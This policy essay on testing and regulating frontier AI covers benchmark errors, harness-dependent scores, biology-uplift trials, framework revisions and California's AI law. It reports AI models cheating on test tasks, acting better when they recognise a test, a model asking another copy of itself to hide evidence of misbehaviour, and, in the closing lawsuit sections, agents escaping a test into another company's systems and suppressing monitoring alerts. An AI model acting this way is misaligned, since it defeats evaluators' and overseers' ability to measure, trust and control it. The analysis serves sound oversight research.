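*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. These errors occurred even though mathematics problems usually have one right answer, which should make them easier to mark than software. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. According to a commercial blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores rose after the correction but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

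Errors like these matter much more for a pass mark than for a ranking. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, knows the right answer to 60% of the questions on a biology test, but a fifth of the answer keys are wrong. It will score about 48%, so it can go on sale if the limit is 50%. When someone fixes the answer keys a year later, the same model will score 60%, and the regulator will have to decide whether to recall it when thousands of companies already use it.

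Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Disclosure may be enough for a research benchmark, but a legal test would need a stricter rule, because a developer with early access could train its model to score below the limit.

### One model, several scores

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls, for example, what it can remember from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. People can solve all of the games.

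ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model must select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations.

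| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under a rule with a limit of 70%, Astra would pass at every setting on the Standard harness and fail at every setting on the other. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, so cost doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing conversations.

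Both harnesses serve a reasonable purpose. The Standard one compares models under equal conditions. The other is closer to what a customer would get, and it is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because a person planning an attack would use whatever settings worked best. A regulator could require the strongest available settings, but someone would then have to show that no stronger ones exist, and better software may appear months after the test.

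A further problem is what to do when a model cheats. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating, METR means that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator counts those attempts:

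| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper bound of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

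Each method has some merit. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden route has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. In a test of hacking ability, that may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure. A legal pass mark would need a definition of cheating, a way to detect it and a rule for scoring it. The wording of the instructions would also matter if, as METR thinks, prompts can change how often a model cheats.

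METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator can combine weak evidence in this way and explain how confident it is. Under a fixed limit of, say, 40 hours, Sol would have passed by METR's usual method and failed by the other two.

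### How long hard tests last

Recent benchmarks have reached the point where the best models score near the maximum, or lost their creators' or users' confidence, within months:

| Benchmark | Start | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Published August 2024 | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 | 5 months |
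| FrontierMath | Published November 2024 | By June 2026, Epoch had found errors in 42% of problems and the best model scored 88% on the hardest tier | 19 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Published March 2026 | Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September 2026 | 6 months |

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented its problems as a test of expert-level mathematics. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of the time. On SWE-bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though broken tasks in the benchmark make both figures doubtful.

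A regulator that revised its tests every year could therefore see models go from almost no success to almost complete success between two revisions. On a dangerous-capability test, this jump would be useful at first, because it would show that a danger had arrived. Afterwards, the regulator could no longer use the test to distinguish a model that slightly exceeds an expert from one that far exceeds every expert. A 50% limit would also block every new frontier model, and the regulator would have to enforce the limit or raise it under pressure from the whole industry.

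A mathematics test can last longer if it uses problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt at each problem in a set of open problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have solved 17 of the problems since the set's launch. As of late October 2026, every solution was more recent than the training data of any model Epoch had tested, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. A computer can also check any solution written as a formal proof.

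Testing models on unsolved problems and checking their answers with software seems unlikely to work for biological weapons. No software can confirm that a new laboratory procedure works, and nobody should want a model to solve an open problem in making a pathogen more dangerous. Safety tests in this area will probably have to keep using problems with known answers, even though such tests become outdated quickly.

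### From biology scores to laboratory work

High scores on biology benchmarks are already hard to interpret. For instance, o3 outscored most expert virologists, and a regulator could read that as proof that the model would help a beginner make a virus. The best test of that interpretation is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

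The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without being taught the methods, they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

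The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The AI group did no better, and both groups did much worse than almost anyone had expected. AI access showed some signs of helping at earlier stages. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

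The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle a pipette teaches things that a written answer can't.

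The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI access had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial also used 2025 models, supplied the equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. It is therefore good evidence that those models didn't make novices broadly competent in eight weeks, but weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help.

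A rule that approved a model when a trial found "no significant uplift" would reward developers for running small trials, since a trial with three people in each group would hardly ever find a significant effect. A safer rule would require the top of the confidence interval to stay below a set limit. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, the model would fail on this trial's results, because the interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. Successes were so few that showing a model is safe would take a much larger trial.

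Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult written and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. This figure is probably an odds ratio, since the largest gain on any one benchmark was about fourfold. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

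The two studies used many of the same models, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference. But the participants and the scoring also differed, and only ten people answered the written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Benchmark scores seem to be a fairly good guide to whether a model can help with planning and analysis, but a much weaker one to whether someone can then do the work by hand.

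More recent evidence on physical work is scarce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 153-person trial for evidence on novices in the laboratory. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. It also reports that AI agents have beaten the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation, tasks that depend less on the user's manual skill. Today's models might therefore do better in a repeat of the trial, but nobody has measured by how much.

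Repeating the trial for every model would be impractical. A researcher who helped run it, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks. Time and staff are the larger obstacles. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly, but acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

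Even a perfect trial would not show how much extra harm results from extra laboratory success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate this, and they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only their opinion, and the same group had just overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory. But a regulator who set a limit on uplift would need an estimate like this.

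### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently in a test than they do elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published experiments in which they trained two OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The trained models took covert actions much less often, but they also reasoned more often about being tested. Further experiments indicated that this awareness was one cause of the better behaviour, so part of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

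An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. A model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests and in 1% of those it does. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests, the measured misbehaviour rate is 2.8%. If a new version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The new version would meet a 2% limit that the old one failed, even though it would be just as dangerous in use.

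METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model, found signs of the same problem. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sound, but it is very hard for a regulator to act on. Under a pass mark, a lower rate of bad behaviour has to count in the model's favour, whereas METR would first want to know why the rate had fallen.

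According to METR, an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR credits OpenAI with monitoring internal use closely and with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. A law could require practices like these or their disclosure. For a regulator deciding how much to trust a low score, knowing about these practices would be more useful than having a more precise score.

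Test awareness may have a smaller effect on dangerous-capability scores. A model has to do badly on purpose to hide what it knows about biology, and evaluators can sometimes bring that knowledge out with further training. But a test that a model passes by scoring low has no built-in defence against deliberate failure, unlike a test that it passes by solving hard problems it has never seen, because it can't fake that ability.

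### What follows for disclosure and for pass marks

A faulty test misleads people under either approach. If a system card reports that Heron scored 48% on a biology test with errors in its answer key, readers will be as wrong about Heron as a regulator would be. Disclosure can at least show the evidence of the fault to someone who might notice it. A law could require developers to report the harness, the number of attempts, the margin of error, any cheating and how they counted it, and the reasons to doubt the result. California's law does not require most of this, so a transparency mandate has the advantage only if legislators require the method as well as the score.

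With a pass mark, someone has to settle those questions before the test begins, and any mistake stays in the law until the law changes. OpenAI could withdraw its support for SWE-bench Pro by publishing a web page, but an agency might have to consult, give notice and answer companies that had trained their models to meet the old limit. Meanwhile, it would have to keep approving or blocking models using a test it knew was faulty. A power to suspend a faulty test immediately would help, but developers with failing models would then look for faults.

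None of this means that each developer should choose its own tests. When Astra came out, many news outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap that is still very large but smaller than the one reported. Readers could correct the mistake only because both models had taken the same test under the same conditions at least once. If OpenAI had reported Astra's score on one set of games and Sol's on another, the two numbers would have been useless for comparing the models.

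Common tests can also be useful well before they are good enough to support a pass mark. FrontierMath ranked models in roughly the right order even with errors in two-fifths of its problems, but those errors could have put some models on the wrong side of a fixed score limit. For a dangerous capability, a regulator could ask every developer for two results from the same test, one under shared settings and one under the strongest settings the developer can find. ARC Prize has started to report both kinds of result on its leaderboard.

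## Document studies: what AI developers disclose

Researchers can study what a developer discloses without access to its models, because the frameworks and system cards are on the web. They score these documents against a list of questions and repeat the scoring later to look for changes. A developer that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

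One of the few scores with several years of results began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which marks AI companies out of 100 for openness on everything from training data to government contracts. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of the third edition and compare them with the first two:

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
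|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources only | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, and the team's own search for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. When the team asked for reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is mildly encouraging for transparency mandates, since companies were evidently willing to disclose much more when asked.

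The fall in 2025 is harder to explain. The team rewrote the indicators and added questions about where training data comes from and how people use the models, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. Anthropic and Mistral were among the six companies whose disclosures the team had to find for itself. The sample also included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. A few very low scores don't account for the whole fall, because the average would still be only about 46 without the bottom two companies, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each.

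The losses were also uneven. Mistral dropped 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Some companies stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Several companies probably became less open, but the 17-point drop in the average is not a reliable measure of how much.

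The index is also only a rough guide to safety disclosure. The 2025 edition has 20 indicators on training data and only ten in its sections on risks and safeguards, so IBM's record score of 95 is weak evidence of how well it tests for dangerous capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but often leave out the detail an outsider would need to rerun them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge whether a model had been trained on the questions.

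Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This fits poorly with the unravelling argument, under which the better companies should keep publishing until only the worst publishes nothing.

### Frameworks and test reports

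Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) focus on catastrophic risk in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assess twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They reason that people may expect AI companies to offer the same level of assurance as other dangerous industries.

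This is a far stricter standard than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to ten subjects. A framework could cover all ten and still fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because airlines and nuclear operators can estimate failure rates from decades of accidents and near misses. Still, companies could close some gaps without better tests, for example by naming the person who decides on a release. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from that November, describes a more basic problem, which is that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world effects.

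*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers' reports often don't give outsiders enough information to confirm a test's quality.

The system card for Heron, the invented model from earlier, reports a score of 62% on a biology test where virologists averaged 45%. A reader can't tell from those numbers whether the virologists answered the same questions, whether they could look things up, or how many attempts Heron had. If the virologists had ten minutes and no internet, Heron's lead means much less.

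*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three model reports from spring 2025. The developers had written them before the checklist existed, so the comparison shows how they ordinarily report. The paper also notes that several developers already share many test details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Following the checklist would therefore not always mean extra work, although some details may be too dangerous to publish.

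A legal duty to report in this way would fill the gap in SB 53 on test methods. A company could still fully describe a weak test, but readers could at least see that it was weak.

### Changes that developers don't announce

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework at one point in time, but companies keep revising their frameworks. The researchers observed that without a changelog, an outsider can't tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how well developers describe their own changes.

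Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely. A change counts as material only if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result.

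For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Suppose Heron's developer used to promise a biology test every three months and now promises one every six:

| What the developer writes about the revision | How Zhu's method would classify the change |
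|---|---|
| "We will now test every six months instead of every three" | Announced |
| "We revised our testing schedule" | Partially announced |
| Nothing about the schedule | Silent |

If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two versions of the "silent revision rate" are:

- strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)
- lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

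If the developer made ten material changes, announced four, hinted at three and left out three, its strict rate would be 60% and its lenient rate 30%. That is close to what Zhu found across the eight revisions for which the study could calculate a rate:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
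| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves them out because there was nothing to compare the changes with. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71%. Anthropic, by contrast, has published redlines, which mark every edit, for five of its seven revisions. These count as fully disclosed and aren't in the average either, so the 64% covers only revisions with an incomplete account.

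Longer explanations didn't seem to help much. The number of separate changes the developer listed mattered more, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, while OpenAI listed twelve for 42 and had a much lower strict rate.

Some of the unannounced changes are important. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020 to 2024 rate. It removed the "2x" and the dates, and said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Regulators therefore no longer have a number to check the threshold against.

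Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%. Neither figure is quite right, because new commitments range from serious restrictions to promises to consider something. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it loosens one part of a commitment and tightens another. Excluding those mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

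The developers also disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to hide anything; the people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added.

The study's biggest weakness is the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass on all 710 commitments, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. Zhu reviewed several hundred of the codes individually, but had also written the rules and knew the hypothesis. The reliability checks were more runs of Claude models. Two of these runs agreed only moderately with the final codes on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, scoring about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the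 usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of that disagreement was over whether to code a revision as announced or partially announced. On a shared sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under the final codes. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern held when the coder changed. An Anthropic model judged Anthropic's revisions, which is a slight concern, though the study's findings do not reflect well on Anthropic.

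The rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a developer splits one promise into three and then loosens all three with a single vague announcement, the strict rate counts three failures. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The new text is public even when a change is silent, so anyone with both versions can compare them. But few customers or journalists will compare two long policies line by line, and sometimes they can't, because the developer replaced a file with changed text without giving it a new version number. This happened with nine files, and two of the replacements contained material changes.

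Zhu's remedy would take developers little work. They would have to list each material change and its direction, and a redline would provide most of that. The European Code of Practice already calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. California requires only a justification, which a company can give at length without saying which promises it altered.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

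Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of what disclosure can do, because its most important change was public. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

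Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals kept going, those rivals would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, in effect replacing a promise to stop in certain conditions.

The argument has some merit, since a careful company that drops out also loses its influence over the others. But it could justify abandoning almost any expensive safeguard, and each company decides for itself whether its rivals are less careful. Two other developers have adopted similar provisions. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets its decisions depend on how much risk a model adds to what competitors'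 models already pose. One advantage of a legal pass mark is that it would also bind rivals, at least those that sell in the same market.

The revision appears to have been legal. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months, but it lets a developer weaken its framework if the developer publishes a justification. It is also unclear whether the pledge was binding under the law, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that closely follows the statute's wording, and a court might treat that as the document the company has to obey.

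Supporters of disclosure can reply that critics knew about the change only because the policy was public. If Anthropic had kept the pledge in an internal memo, it could have dropped it without outsiders noticing, and legislators would have had one less reason to doubt voluntary promises. Making such changes visible is a benefit of disclosure, and roughly what the experts behind SB 53 hoped it would do.

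Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's revision, Zhu classifies 56 as weakenings, removals or relocations, 4 as strengthenings and 26 as additions. Anthropic explained the end of the pause commitment at length, but didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes in its account. For example, Anthropic never mentioned in that account that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It usually publishes a redline, but didn't for this revision, its largest.

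### California's first year

SB 53 had little to do with the existence of safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in September 2024 only four companies had published one, and another 13 had promised to do so by February 2025 under commitments they signed at a summit in Seoul. *International AI Safety Report 2025* records that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect. The prospect of legislation may have hurried some companies, but the Seoul deadline had passed well before California's governor signed the law.

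Companies that publish voluntarily may not keep their word, though. The same update cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their model weights. SB 53's most important addition is to let the attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own framework.

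California's law also seems to have led Anthropic and OpenAI to write separate documents aimed at regulators, though the European Code may have contributed as much. Anthropic's compliance framework dates from December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies already had a policy to guide their own decisions about dangerous models. Anthropic has revised its compliance framework several times and lists the changes, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

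There is no sign yet that the duty to justify revisions has made them clearer. In Zhu's study, the strict rate was 60% for three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, and some of the later ones may have been harder to summarise.

Outsiders can't yet judge the reports that companies file with the state, because they are confidential. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that developers had to start reporting using the contact details on the Office of Emergency Services' website, before the office had released its official system.

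In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

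OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

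The case shows how hard it is to enforce rules that a company writes for itself. OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests that determined whether it applied, and published its interpretation of the rule when it released the model. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. A similar principle for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, but it might also encourage them to promise less.

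In September the group made a similar complaint about three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), relaying a Fortune report, explains that OpenAI's May framework requires it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project couldn't find those tiers in the system cards. OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

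According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so the two documents aren't interchangeable. But OpenAI may have assigned a tier internally and left it out of the system card. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, though a regulator could probably find out with one request for documents.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, relying on laws older than SB 53. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. No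 court has yet ruled on either claim.

The older laws may be more useful here. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 mainly offers fines. The suit's financial penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe about $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably still matter more.

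California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published since the attack.

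Disclosure has therefore helped a regulator act. But the case could discourage other developers from publishing bad news when no law requires it, since a company that said less in October would have given the state less to quote. The figure of about 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which had served it with a subpoena that month. A power to demand information avoids this problem, because the company can't protect itself by keeping quiet.

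Opinion has moved toward stronger rules. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert told the magazine that tighter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. In a November report, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the researchers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives those incident reports.

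Eight days after that report, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would change the law's basic approach. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent safety testing during training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. The legislature would still have to decide whether a baseline standard means a required score, a required set of tests or only minimum contents for a framework.

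## Disclosure laws for pollution, water and workplaces

Disclosure laws for pollution, drinking water and workplaces have a much longer record than California's AI law. They are also the closest comparison, because the people at risk usually can't protect themselves by buying from someone else. Few people who live beside a chemical plant are its customers, and a household can't easily switch water suppliers.

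### Reported pollution and measured pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory has collected data on releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Plants that handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much they released into the air, water or soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures. In one review, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 581 chemicals on the list. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so it is close to a pure transparency mandate.

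Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, compared companies' share returns when the EPA first published the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989, with the returns investors would normally have expected. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, which would be only about 0.1% for a company worth $4 billion. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Other news could also have moved the prices, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't show that any of its plants polluted less.

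Reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to tell how much of this decline the inventory caused, because nobody had collected such figures before and plants outside the inventory didn't report theirs. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) notes that the existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies, which can't measure the inventory's effect on emissions.

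Later figures have the same problem. According to EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2017* (2019), total releases fell by 7% between 2007 and 2017, or by 37% excluding metal mining. Electric utilities contributed most to the decline. EPA (2017) attributes a 56% drop in air releases between 2005 and 2015 to utilities that moved away from coal and installed pollution controls. They might well have done both without the inventory, since other regulations and cheap natural gas also encouraged these changes.

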